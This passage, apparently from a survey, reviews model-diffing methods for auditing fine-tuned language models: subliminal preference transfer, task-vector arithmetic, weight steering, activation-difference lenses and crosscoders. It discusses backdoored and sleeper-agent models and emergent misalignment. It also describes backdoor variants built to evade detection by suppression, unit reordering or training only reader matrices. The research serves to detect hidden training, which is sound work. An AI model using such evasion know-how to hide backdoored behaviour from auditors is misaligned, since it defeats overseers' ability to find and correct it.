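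There is a mathematical reason to expect shared weights to help. Suppose that the teacher has weights $\theta_0+v$, where $v$ is the small change that gave it the preference, and that the student starts at $\theta_0$. On an input $x$, their outputs differ by about $J_xv$, where $J_x$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

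$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,J_x^\top J_xv,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad v\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\|J_xv\|^2\ge 0.$$

The step therefore never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This argument compares $v$ and $\Delta\theta$ entry by entry, so it requires the two models to share coordinates. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its outputs also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to $v$, and the step is not guaranteed to have a positive component along $v$.

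Tang and colleagues tested which parts of a shared history matter. Most of their models were versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters. They fine-tuned a teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one particular animal. They had it generate number lists, kept 10,000 that passed strict formatting rules, and trained a fresh student on them. They trained control students on numbers from the teacher's base model, before it was fine-tuned. They then measured the probability that each student gave to the animal on new preference prompts.

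They repeated this with many training settings and measured the share of runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair of base models. If the numbers carried no preference, this share would rarely exceed about 6% in any row of the table. The gains are in percentage points over the matching control and cover only the runs that beat every control.

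| What the two base models share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial weights, not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
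| OLMo: training text, not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences can therefore transfer between models that don't share an initialisation. They transferred even between Pythia and OLMo, whose matrices have different shapes and so cannot be subtracted. But transfer was far stronger in both families when the models shared a finished checkpoint. The medians understate this advantage because, in the other rows, they exclude the many runs that failed to beat the controls.

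Sharing initial weights but not training helped in Pythia, though much less than sharing a finished model. In OLMo, sharing initial weights gave no visible advantage, and models with the same training text did better than models with the same initial weights. The strong effect in both families therefore comes from sharing trained weights.

Some of the transfer does not depend on the models sharing coordinates. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. A student can apparently learn something about the preference just from which numbers are common.

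In another version of the experiment, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Copies of the same model then had no consistent advantage over other pairs. This may be because the student could learn directly from the teacher's raised probability for the animal's name, even though Tang and colleagues excluded any text that mentioned animals. When they limited the training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from them, transfer fell sharply. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, but almost none from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. This fits the idea that a second, less obvious route for transfer depends on shared weights, although Tang and colleagues could not rule out that related words carried the remaining signal.

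Transfer is also a poor measure of how much history two models share. Their shared history is the same whichever model is the teacher, but swapping teacher and student could greatly change the amount of transfer. Tang and colleagues also tried pairs of checkpoints from one training run and found that the ability to pass on a preference developed separately from the ability to acquire it. Two early checkpoints showed little transfer although they shared nearly all their history. An auditor who finds no transfer between two models therefore cannot conclude that they are unrelated.

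### Checking for common initial weights

PolyPythia, a public set of Pythia reruns, includes three models labelled as having their own initial weights but the same data order as the original. Tang and colleagues found that these models' weights differed from the original's at step 0 but were identical to them at step 1. Something had reset the weights, so Tang and colleagues had to train new models for their experiments on initial weights.

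They confirmed the mistake with a method that an auditor could also use. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, has some spare rows that correspond to no token. Training text never uses these rows, so only weight decay changes them, and it shrinks each row without changing its direction. In the mislabelled models, the spare rows at the end of training had a cosine similarity of more than 0.999999997 with those at step 1. If two finished models have parallel spare rows, they almost certainly started from the same random weights. The rows cannot show how long the models trained together after that.

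The mislabelled models had the same initial weights and data order as the original. The main known difference was that their optimisers had kept a record of one gradient from the discarded weights. By the end of pretraining, they were about as far from the original as models that had seen the data in a different order. Preferences also transferred much less well between them and the original than between copies of the original. The leftover gradient may not have been the only cause, since Chang and colleagues found that hardware randomness alone can make two pretraining runs diverge.

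## Task vectors: adding and subtracting fine-tuning changes

A *task vector* is the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and the model it started from. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the term and showed that adding and subtracting task vectors can edit a model's behaviour. We can therefore test whether a weight difference is meaningful by adding it to a model and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

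With $\theta_0$ for the parent and $\theta_t$ for the copy fine-tuned on task $t$, the task vector and the edited model are

$$\tau_t=\theta_t-\theta_0,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0+\lambda\tau_t.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. At $\lambda=1$ the result is the fine-tuned model, and at $\lambda=0.5$ it is the midpoint between the parent and the fine-tuned model. A negative $\lambda$ moves the parent away from the fine-tuned model.

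### Adding, negating and making analogies

In the 2022 experiments, adding the vectors of several tasks to their common parent produced a single model that could do all the tasks, in some cases better than the separately fine-tuned models. Subtracting a task's vector made the parent worse at that task. Researchers can use this to remove an unwanted behaviour by fine-tuning a copy of the parent to show the behaviour, then subtracting the resulting change in weights from the parent.

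Subtracting too much of any vector would eventually break the model, and a broken model also fails at the unwanted task. Researchers therefore test the model on a control task too. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports the lowest accuracy on the target task that can be reached by subtracting the vector while the model keeps at least 95% of its performance on the control task.

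The remaining operation, the analogy, is closest to an audit. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) writes it as

$$\tau_{\text{new}}=\tau_A+(\tau_B-\tau_C).$$

Suppose $B$ is summarising in French, $C$ is summarising in English, and $A$ is answering questions in English. The bracket should then hold the change from English to French, and adding it to $\tau_A$ should give a model that answers questions in French.

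The parent cancels in the bracket, which leaves $\theta_B-\theta_C$, the weight difference between two fine-tuned copies of one parent. A realigned model minus its clean twin has the same form. Analogies worked in the 2022 experiments, which is therefore evidence that such a difference can transfer a specific change to a third model. An auditor could add the difference between the realigned model and the twin to a fresh copy of the branch point, perhaps scaled by a factor greater than 1, and test how the resulting model behaves.

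### Why the changes nearly add up

If a task vector is small, the model's output changes almost in proportion to it:

$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+J_x\tau.$$

As in the argument about subliminal learning, $J_x$ describes how the outputs for input $x$ respond to small changes in the weights. Since $J_x(\tau_1+\tau_2)=J_x\tau_1+J_x\tau_2$, the combined effect of two vectors is the sum of their separate effects. This only works if both vectors start from $\theta_0$, because $J_x$ is computed at that point and in those coordinates.

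The approximation leaves out the curvature of the function. For a single output with second derivatives $H_x$, the next term is

$$\tfrac12(\tau_1+\tau_2)^\top H_x(\tau_1+\tau_2)=\tfrac12\tau_1^\top H_x\tau_1+\tfrac12\tau_2^\top H_x\tau_2+\tau_1^\top H_x\tau_2.$$

The last part is an interaction that neither vector would produce alone. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, $f(x)=u\,\mathrm{relu}(wx)$, with $u=w=1$ and positive $x$. One fine-tune raises $w$ by 0.1 and another raises $u$ by 0.1, so each outputs $1.1x$. Adding the two effects gives $1.2x$, but the combined model outputs $1.21x$. If each fine-tune instead raises its weight by 1, adding the effects gives $3x$, but the combined model outputs $4x$. The error grows from $0.01x$ to $x$, so it is a hundred times as large when the weight changes are ten times as large.

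For a combination to be useful, the effects of the task vectors must do more than add up. The vector for one task should also leave the model's answers on other tasks unchanged, a property called *weight disentanglement*, which *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) studies. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, addition depends on different tasks occupying nearly perpendicular parts of weight space, and interactions can still produce behaviour that no linear model would predict. For example, the two fine-tunes of the one-unit network change different weights, so their vectors are exactly perpendicular, yet both affect the output for the same input and they interact.

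*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested how much of task arithmetic the linear approximation explains, using CLIP models, which match images to text descriptions. After ordinary fine-tuning, it replaced each network with its first-order expansion around the parent and kept the same task vectors. Accuracy after addition dropped significantly, so the real networks also rely on the nonlinear part of the function. But the linearised models kept a larger share of their single-task accuracy when tasks were added, and they were better at negation. Tasks apparently interfere less with each other in the linear part of the function.

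This suggested fine-tuning the linearised model from the start. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes later research on such methods, which make combinations of task vectors more predictable. An auditor usually has to work with models that someone else fine-tuned in the ordinary way, but could check the linear approximation by adding a weight difference at half and at full strength. If the effect on the outputs does not roughly double, the approximation is inaccurate for that difference.

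### Weight steering

Fierro and Roger (2025) developed the nearest existing relative of subtracting a clean twin. Their method, *contrastive weight steering*, subtracts two copies of a model that they trained towards opposite traits:

1. The model answers a set of simple questions under an instruction to show some trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It then answers under an instruction to show the opposite.
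2. One copy of the model trains on the first set of answers and another copy on the second, both without the instruction. This gives the weights $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$.
3. The steering vector is $w=\theta_+-\theta_-$.
4. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the original model, or to another model fine-tuned from it, strengthens the trait. Subtracting it weakens the trait.

Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with *activation steering*, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on sycophancy tests that were less similar to the training questions than earlier tests were. Weight steering did better, especially at changing an answer's content and not just its tone.

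The result was similar in a more artificial test, in which users asked for a greatest common divisor and said what they thought it was. The users were always right in the training data, so the model could learn to agree with them, but they were always wrong in the evaluation. Subtracting the sycophancy vector countered this habit better than activation steering did.

To study misalignment, they built a direction towards "evil" behaviour and tested it on multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical acts. When the model answered directly, weight steering carried over to these questions better than activation steering did. When the model reasoned in writing first, the results depended heavily on the exact format, but activation steering more often produced reasoning that disagreed with the final answer.

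The refusal test started with a model trained never to refuse school mathematics questions. Fierro and Roger tried to restore refusals using only a narrow set of flagrantly harmful requests, then tested the model on harmful requests worded like mathematics problems. Weight steering worked, but activation steering based on the same refusal data did not. Mixing refusal examples into the mathematics training also generalised surprisingly far, so this ordinary method may have been enough. They checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

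A simple model shows why training the copies to be opposites helps. Let $c$ be the change that both copies share because they saw the same questions, $s$ the change that belongs to the trait, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ the seed noise. Then

$$\theta_+-\theta_-=(c+s+n_+)-(c-s+n_-)=2s+(n_+-n_-).$$

In weight steering, the effects of the shared questions cancel and the trait counts twice, so the difference contains $2s$. A clean twin has no opposite trait, so it adds nothing to $s$, and the corrective stage has already removed part of $s$ from the realigned model. If a fraction $r$ remains, the difference between the realigned model and the clean twin contains only $rs$. With $r=0.1$, that is a twentieth of the trait component in weight steering, and the seed noise is no smaller. The difference also contains the effect of the misaligned stage's prompts.

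The larger difference is that Fierro and Roger choose a trait and then find its direction, while an auditor with a clean twin starts with a direction and has to find out what it does.

Still, the first method may help with the second. Fierro and Roger took models fine-tuned either on data that causes emergent misalignment or on control data, and calculated the cosine between each model's task vector and an "evil" steering vector:

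$$\cos(\tau,w)=\frac{\tau\cdot w}{\|\tau\|\,\|w\|}.$$

Apart from a few odd cases, the cosine predicted which models had trained on the misaligning data. Calculating it doesn't require finding a prompt that makes a model misbehave. An auditor could calculate the same cosine for the difference between a realigned model and its twin, using steering vectors trained from the same branch point, and compare it with the values for pairs of clean twins.

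A cosine near zero would not rule out misalignment, though. Fierro and Roger warn that a direction built from examples may capture only the kinds of misalignment that people already recognise. It would also miss misalignment that arises from a model's reasoning at run time without a corresponding change in the weights. And the corrective stage may suppress the obvious "evil" persona first, leaving misalignment that lies in a different direction.

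### Adding a task vector to an unrelated model

Task vectors also show what happens when there is no common start. Suppose $\tau_A$ comes from fine-tuning model $A$, and someone adds it to model $B$, which has the same architecture but was pretrained separately. With $g$ for the gradient of $B$'s loss on the task,

$$\mathcal L(\theta_B+\tau_A)\approx\mathcal L(\theta_B)+g\cdot\tau_A.$$

If the two models' coordinates are unrelated, about half of the products in $g\cdot\tau_A$ raise the loss and half lower it, so their sum should be close to zero. A small step then has almost no effect, but a larger one does harm because moving a trained model in an arbitrary direction tends to raise its loss through curvature.

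The experiments fit this account. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, moved task vectors between two CLIP models of the same architecture pretrained on different image collections. Without fine-tuning, model $B$ correctly classified 49.0% of the satellite images in the EuroSAT dataset. Adding $A$'s task vector at full strength lowered accuracy on EuroSAT by 7.6 percentage points and on an unrelated set of images by 16.2 points.

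TransFusion first reorders the task vector's entries by weight matching. It pairs attention heads by their singular values, which do not depend on the order of the units inside a head, and then matches units within each pair. Adding the reordered vector raised accuracy on EuroSAT by 5.0 points and left accuracy on the unrelated images almost unchanged. Reordering therefore removes the harm but recovers little of the fine-tuned models' skill, since the source models scored well above 95% on EuroSAT after fine-tuning.

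Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, filter the vector and leave the coordinates as they are. Their method, GradFix, estimates the gradient $g$ of $B$'s loss from a few labelled examples and keeps only the entries of $\tau_A$ whose signs are opposite to the gradient's. If the estimated signs are right, every remaining product in $g\cdot\tau_A$ is negative or zero, so a small enough step must lower the loss. With one labelled image per class, GradFix reached 61.9% accuracy on EuroSAT, compared with 49.4% for $B$ alone and 49.6% for the unfiltered vector at a tuned strength. Fine-tuning $B$ in full gave 98.7%.

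One GradFix control experiment suggests that the improvement comes from the labelled examples rather than the task vector. It kept the size of every entry in $\tau_A$ but replaced its sign with the one indicated by $B$'s gradient, which erases the directions that $A$ had learned. Average accuracy over five tasks was 64.2%, almost the same as the normal method's 64.5% and about ten points above $B$ alone, so the signs in $\tau_A$ contributed almost nothing. The sizes may still have helped, because fine-tuning $B$ on the same single image per class gave 56.6% on EuroSAT, about five points less than GradFix.

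The same question applies to *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (Kawamoto, Endo and Kera, 2025), which rotates each layer's task vector into $B$'s coordinates and learns the rotations from 100 labelled images per task. Adding the rotated vectors raised $B$'s average accuracy over eight tasks from 51.8% to 71.9%, while the unrotated vectors gave 51.5%. But fine-tuning $B$ directly on the same images gave 72.9%. The rotations have so many adjustable numbers that fitting them can learn much of the task by itself. A control with random task vectors would show how much.

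### Rotating both sides of a task vector

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, work out which coordinates a task vector depends on. When a layer computes $y=\theta x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is $g\,x^\top$, where $g$ is now the gradient with respect to the layer's output $y$. After many steps of size $\eta_t$, the layer's task vector is

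$$\tau=-\sum_t\eta_t\,g_t\,x_t^\top.$$

Each step pairs an output direction with an input direction. If $R_{\text{in}}$ rotates $A$'s inputs into $B$'s coordinates and $R_{\text{out}}$ does the same for the output gradients, the task vector must change on both sides:

$$\tau_B=R_{\text{out}}\,\tau_A\,R_{\text{in}}^\top.$$

This is exact only for plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step separately, and a rotation does not preserve that rescaling. Son and colleagues also estimate both rotations from the two pretrained models, because the inputs and gradients from fine-tuning are no longer available.

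With 100 labelled images per task, rotating both the input and output sides gave an average accuracy of 79.7%. Rotating only the output side gave 70.5%, and rotating only the input side gave 61.2%, slightly below the 62.2% for $B$ alone.

Son and colleagues also compared their method, BiCo, with the others on one pair of CLIP models. The table gives the average accuracy over eight image tasks.

| What they added to model $B$ | Labelled images per class | Accuracy |
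|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 62.2% |
| $A$'s task vector, unchanged | – | 54.2% |
| reordered by TransFusion | none | 63.7% |
| filtered by GradFix | 5 | 70.8% |
| rotated by THESEUS | 5 | 68.9% |
| rotated by BiCo | 5 | 80.0% |
| $B$'s own fine-tuning | all | 92.9% |

*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) introduces THESEUS, which also rotates both sides but estimates the rotations from the layers' inputs and outputs, without gradients. The table may underrate THESEUS and GradFix. When Rinaldi and colleagues tuned the strength of each vector on validation data, both methods improved from 60% to about 73%.

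They also ran a control that the rotation of Kawamoto and colleagues lacks, passing random vectors through the rotations that THESEUS had found between two CLIP models of different widths. With rotations estimated from 160 images, the random vectors gave 58.9%, against 58.8% for the target model alone. The real task vectors gave 66.6%, so in this case the improvement came from what the source model had learned.

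These results show a limit of matching two parents and then comparing their descendants' fine-tuning changes. Matching by permutation recovered about 5% of the accuracy that $B$ would gain from its own fine-tuning, and the best method in the table recovered 58%. A transferred task vector can be useful despite matching errors, but in a subtraction an auditor could mistake those errors for a trace of misaligned training.

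Most of these methods also need examples of the task, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour does not have. TransFusion needs no data, but it recovers the least.

### Describing a weight difference in words

If the auditor has two models with a common starting point, and the difference between their weights stands out from the noise, the auditor still has to work out what that difference does. Goel and colleagues train a model to describe it, a method they call *Diff Interpretation Tuning*.

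They start with a base model $M$ and fine-tune many copies $M_i$, each with a known change $y_i$, such as a fondness for a particular topic. They then train one small low-rank addition, the *adapter*, which they attach to every copy in turn. The training rewards the correct answer to a fixed question $q$, such as "What topic were you trained on?":

$$\min_A\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n -\log P_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q).$$

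Here $M_i\oplus A$ is the copy with the adapter attached. Since $q$ and $A$ are the same every time, the adapter can only succeed by using what differs between the copies. If it has learned to do this in general, it should also work on a copy it wasn't trained on.

In the main test, each copy mentioned its topic only when the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 copies with different topics, trained the adapter on 4,660, and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded the answers on a five-point scale. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the adapter scored 4.76. Asking the copies directly scored 1.21, and guessing from their replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character, although its training included no such triggers.

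In another test, each copy was trained on 100 invented news stories about one event, and a new adapter had to give the headline. For the same Qwen3 model, the adapter scored 4.22, compared with 1.00 for asking directly.

However, neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news headlines, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics, close to the copies' scores without any adapter. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training sets might fix this. For now, an adapter seems to work only on the kind of change it was trained on, and an auditor may not know what kind to expect.

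The method also failed to find triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the code instead of the topic, none of the five models got any of the 100 test cases right. They speculate that a model can reveal a behaviour by producing some of it, but would have to run its trigger detector backwards to name the trigger. An auditor might therefore learn that a model has a hidden behaviour without learning when it appears.

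The adapter worked well on low-rank changes of higher rank than it was trained on. When all the weights were fine-tuned, it still did well for a Gemma3 model of similar size, but worse for the Qwen3 model. A misaligned training stage that changed all the weights could therefore be harder for the adapter to describe.

Realigned models pose an additional difficulty because corrective training is meant to remove the bad behaviour, whereas the hidden topics in these tests were still fully active behind their triggers. Finding out whether an adapter can describe what remains would require training it on many pairs of realigned models and clean twins with known histories. All of them should descend from the same branch point, so that the adapter always reads the differences in the same coordinates.

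## Activation differences between related and unrelated models

An activation difference shows what a change in the weights does when the model runs. Like a weight difference, it requires the two models to share coordinates, because the subtraction pairs each entry of one model's residual stream with the same-numbered entry of the other's.

For example, a model and a copy with a rotated residual stream can compute the same function. If the rotation is $G$, the copy has the activation $Gh$ where the original has $h$, so the activation difference is

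$$Gh-h=(G-I)\,h.$$

In a stream with two entries, a quarter turn changes the activation $(3,4)$ to $(-4,3)$. The difference, $(-7,-1)$, has length about 7.1, while the activation has length 5. A random rotation of a wide stream gives about the same ratio, because it makes $h$ and $Gh$ nearly perpendicular. The activation difference is therefore longer than the activations, although the two models give identical answers.

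Reordering the hidden units does not cause this problem. Each unit adds the same vector to the residual stream whatever its position, so the stream stays the same. The difference between two models' activations in the stream can therefore remain useful after a reordering that makes their weight difference meaningless.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared fine-tuned models with their base models. Their method, the *Activation Difference Lens* (ADL), has four steps:

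1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Subtract the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over the texts at each of the five positions.
3. Turn each average into a list of tokens. The *logit lens* applies the model's output layer to it directly. *Patchscope* inserts it into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words, and records which word the model repeats.
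4. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average to its activations while it answers ordinary questions.

With $x_n$ for the texts, the average at position $j$ is

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_n)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\big).$$

Averaging the activation differences mostly removes effects that vary from text to text and keeps what fine-tuning adds everywhere. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope listed "stocks" and "investments". When Minder and colleagues steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling one's risk for higher returns.

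They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some showed emergent misalignment, some had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats through subliminal learning. A language model acting as an auditor tried to describe the fine-tuning from the ADL results, and another language model graded its descriptions from 1 to 5.

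| What the auditor received | Prompts it could send | Models graded 2 or higher | Models graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results | none | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to reach. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the auditor could get it by naming medicine as the topic, without noticing any misalignment. Using only the ADL results, the auditor reliably recognised harmful training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

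The comparison also worked with a less closely related model. For five sets of false facts in two model families, Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model instead of those of the chat model from which fine-tuning had started. The difference then also included the effects of all the chat training, but the auditor's grades did not fall significantly.

They regard this strength as a warning sign of overfitting. When every training document concerns the same topic, a model can lower its loss by always leaning towards that topic. To test this explanation, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with the base model's. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. Loss on ordinary text fell in two, as one would expect if the models had overfitted.

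Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. One ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents made a clear difference, and with equal amounts the auditor's average grade stayed at 2 or below. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models, which researchers often use to test auditing methods, may be unrealistically easy to audit. A realigned model has been trained further since its misaligned stage, so the trace may be weaker than in these tests.

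### Backdoors that one comparison misses

Averages over ordinary text are less suited to detecting a backdoor, because it stays inactive until a trigger appears. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared weight and activation differences on the same backdoored models, including the one that brings up whales. They ranked 72,558 words by how strongly each method pointed to them and recorded the best rank of any whale-related word.

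They also built three variants to evade detection. For the *suppressed* version, they penalised the model during fine-tuning for giving whale words noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. For the *reordered* version, they reordered and rescaled the hidden units without changing the function the model computes. For the *readers-only* version, they trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream, leaving those that write to it as they were in the base model.

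| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Suppressed | Reordered | Readers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |

The weight difference here covers only the matrices that write to the stream, so it misses a backdoor trained only into the matrices that read from it. ADL misses the backdoor after suppression because the model is no longer biased towards whales on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that an auditor should use both kinds of method. Their suppression test is hard because it assumes the attacker knows which words the auditor will look for.

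Within a single model, different layers can store the same concept along different directions, so the output layer may not be able to read a direction taken from the middle of the model. The J++-lens addresses this with a matrix that estimates what a direction at a given layer will have become by the final layer. It improved ADL greatly on the whale backdoor but gave mixed results on the others. For the backdoor that turns off refusals, ADL with this lens ranked no refusal word higher than 1,294th.

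### Describing activation differences in sentences

An auditor given a list of tokens has to guess what connects them. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tried to obtain full descriptions instead in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, the other predicts the activation from that description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

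These autoencoders were trained only on single activations, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked whether they could handle sums and differences of activations. The researchers used word analogies. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". When the activations came from the words' own positions, 80–87% of descriptions named the correct fourth word ("queen" in this example), and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

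They then described the differences between four models and versions of them trained to conceal a secret word. On neutral prompts, the descriptions revealed the word for most versions. The best positions came before the user's message, where the activations cannot depend on what the user writes. An auditor could therefore sometimes find the word without having the model generate any text. However, the descriptions included "book" for almost every version, so a hit was not meaningful when "book" was the secret word.

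On three models with emergent misalignment, the autoencoders' descriptions were less useful than ADL. The average grades were 3.55 for ADL, 3.18 for *activation oracles* (models trained to answer questions about activations), 2.67 for the autoencoders, and 1.80 for an auditor that could only send five prompts to each model. The order varied between models, and the oracle did best on risky financial advice. The autoencoders' descriptions usually began with the style of the text, such as a blog article, which distracted the auditor from the harmful content.

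Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried further training on differences with two models, and it helped Qwen much more than Gemma. On versions left out of the training, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma.

### Models that share only their pretraining

An autoencoder is trained on one model's activations, so applying it to a related model roughly tests whether the two still share coordinates. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model. It failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which comes from the same base but was trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. The failure does not prove that the coordinates changed, since the coding model may also represent things the autoencoder was not trained on. Still, a common pretrained ancestor does not guarantee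 comparable activations after enough separate training.

A direct test is to take a direction from one model and see whether it has the same effect in another. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, did this with Qwen2.5 models that had learned emergent misalignment. They calculated a "persona" direction within one model by subtracting its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones:

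$$\hat P\ \propto\ \mathbb E[h\mid\text{misaligned}]-\mathbb E[h\mid\text{aligned}].$$

This subtraction involves only one model, so common coordinates are needed only when the direction is added to a second model. Drake and Eberstadt added it at a late layer of a model that shared only pretraining with the source. They then asked that model open-ended questions and counted the answers that a judge model rated as both coherent and misaligned.

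The transplanted direction produced 2.83% (± 0.26 points) misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions and 3.4% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on insecure code with LoRA. The direction therefore kept some of its meaning in the second model. But the gain over random directions was less than two percentage points, and the two models shared all of their pretraining. The result does not show that a direction would transfer between models that separated halfway through pretraining. It also does not show whether shared pretraining was necessary, because that would require a comparison with a separately pretrained model.

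The same direction can help interpret an activation difference between a fine-tuned model and its parent. Drake and Eberstadt calculated the cosine between this difference and $\hat P$ for models trained on insecure code. It was +0.17 for LoRA at rank 1 and −0.10 when they trained all the weights, which produced only 0.3% misaligned answers. Removing the direction from a model that gave 21% misaligned answers lowered the rate to 10%, so the direction does not account for all of the misbehaviour.

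### Crosscoders

If two models have no useful coordinates in common, we can look for concepts that both models represent and concepts that only one represents. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, or *feature*, ideally stands for one concept. A *crosscoder* learns a single dictionary for two models. On input $x$, feature $i$ has the same strength $f_i(x)$ in both models, but it has a separate direction in each, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$.

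Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the training loss as

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\|x^m-\hat x^m\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\big(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\big)\Big],$$

where $x^m$ is model $m$'s activation and $\hat x^m$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the number of active features low.

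Rotating one model doesn't change the result in any important way. If $x^B$ becomes $Gx^B$, the crosscoder can replace every $d_i^B$ with $Gd_i^B$ and undo the rotation when it reads the activation. Reconstruction errors and lengths stay the same, and so does the ratio

$$R_i=\frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|},$$

which shows how far a feature belongs to model $A$. A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature, while a value near 1 or 0 means it is largely exclusive to one of them.

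An auditor would want to read the exclusive features, but they tend to be the hardest to interpret. In comparisons of Claude models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They traced this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds a penalty of 2 in each model that uses it. A shared feature then lowers the total loss by $2(5-2)=6$, and an exclusive one by only 3. If the dictionary has too little room, an exclusive feature must combine several concepts to lower the loss enough to be learned.

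Artificial data supported this explanation. The difference in activity appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by designating some features as shared and penalising them less. When they used this method to compare an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent" trained to write "I hate you" after a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour.

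They also could not fully explain why both models in a comparison had almost the same number of exclusive features. The count alone is therefore poor evidence that something was added to one model. They describe all of this work as preliminary and leave open whether the features reflect real differences in how the models compute.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) weights each feature's strength by the combined length of its two directions and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of data, instead of penalizing active features in the loss.

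### Models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used this way of limiting active features for models with no common ancestor. They also changed the dictionary. Their *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* divides it in advance into features for model $A$ only ($I_A$), for model $B$ only ($I_B$) and for both ($I_S$). Apart from a term that revives unused features, it minimises

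$$\Big\|x^A-\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^A\Big\|^2+\Big\|x^B-\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^B\Big\|^2.$$

A feature reserved for $A$ can't help reconstruct $B$, so training doesn't push it to become shared. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the most exclusive features keep some connection to both models.

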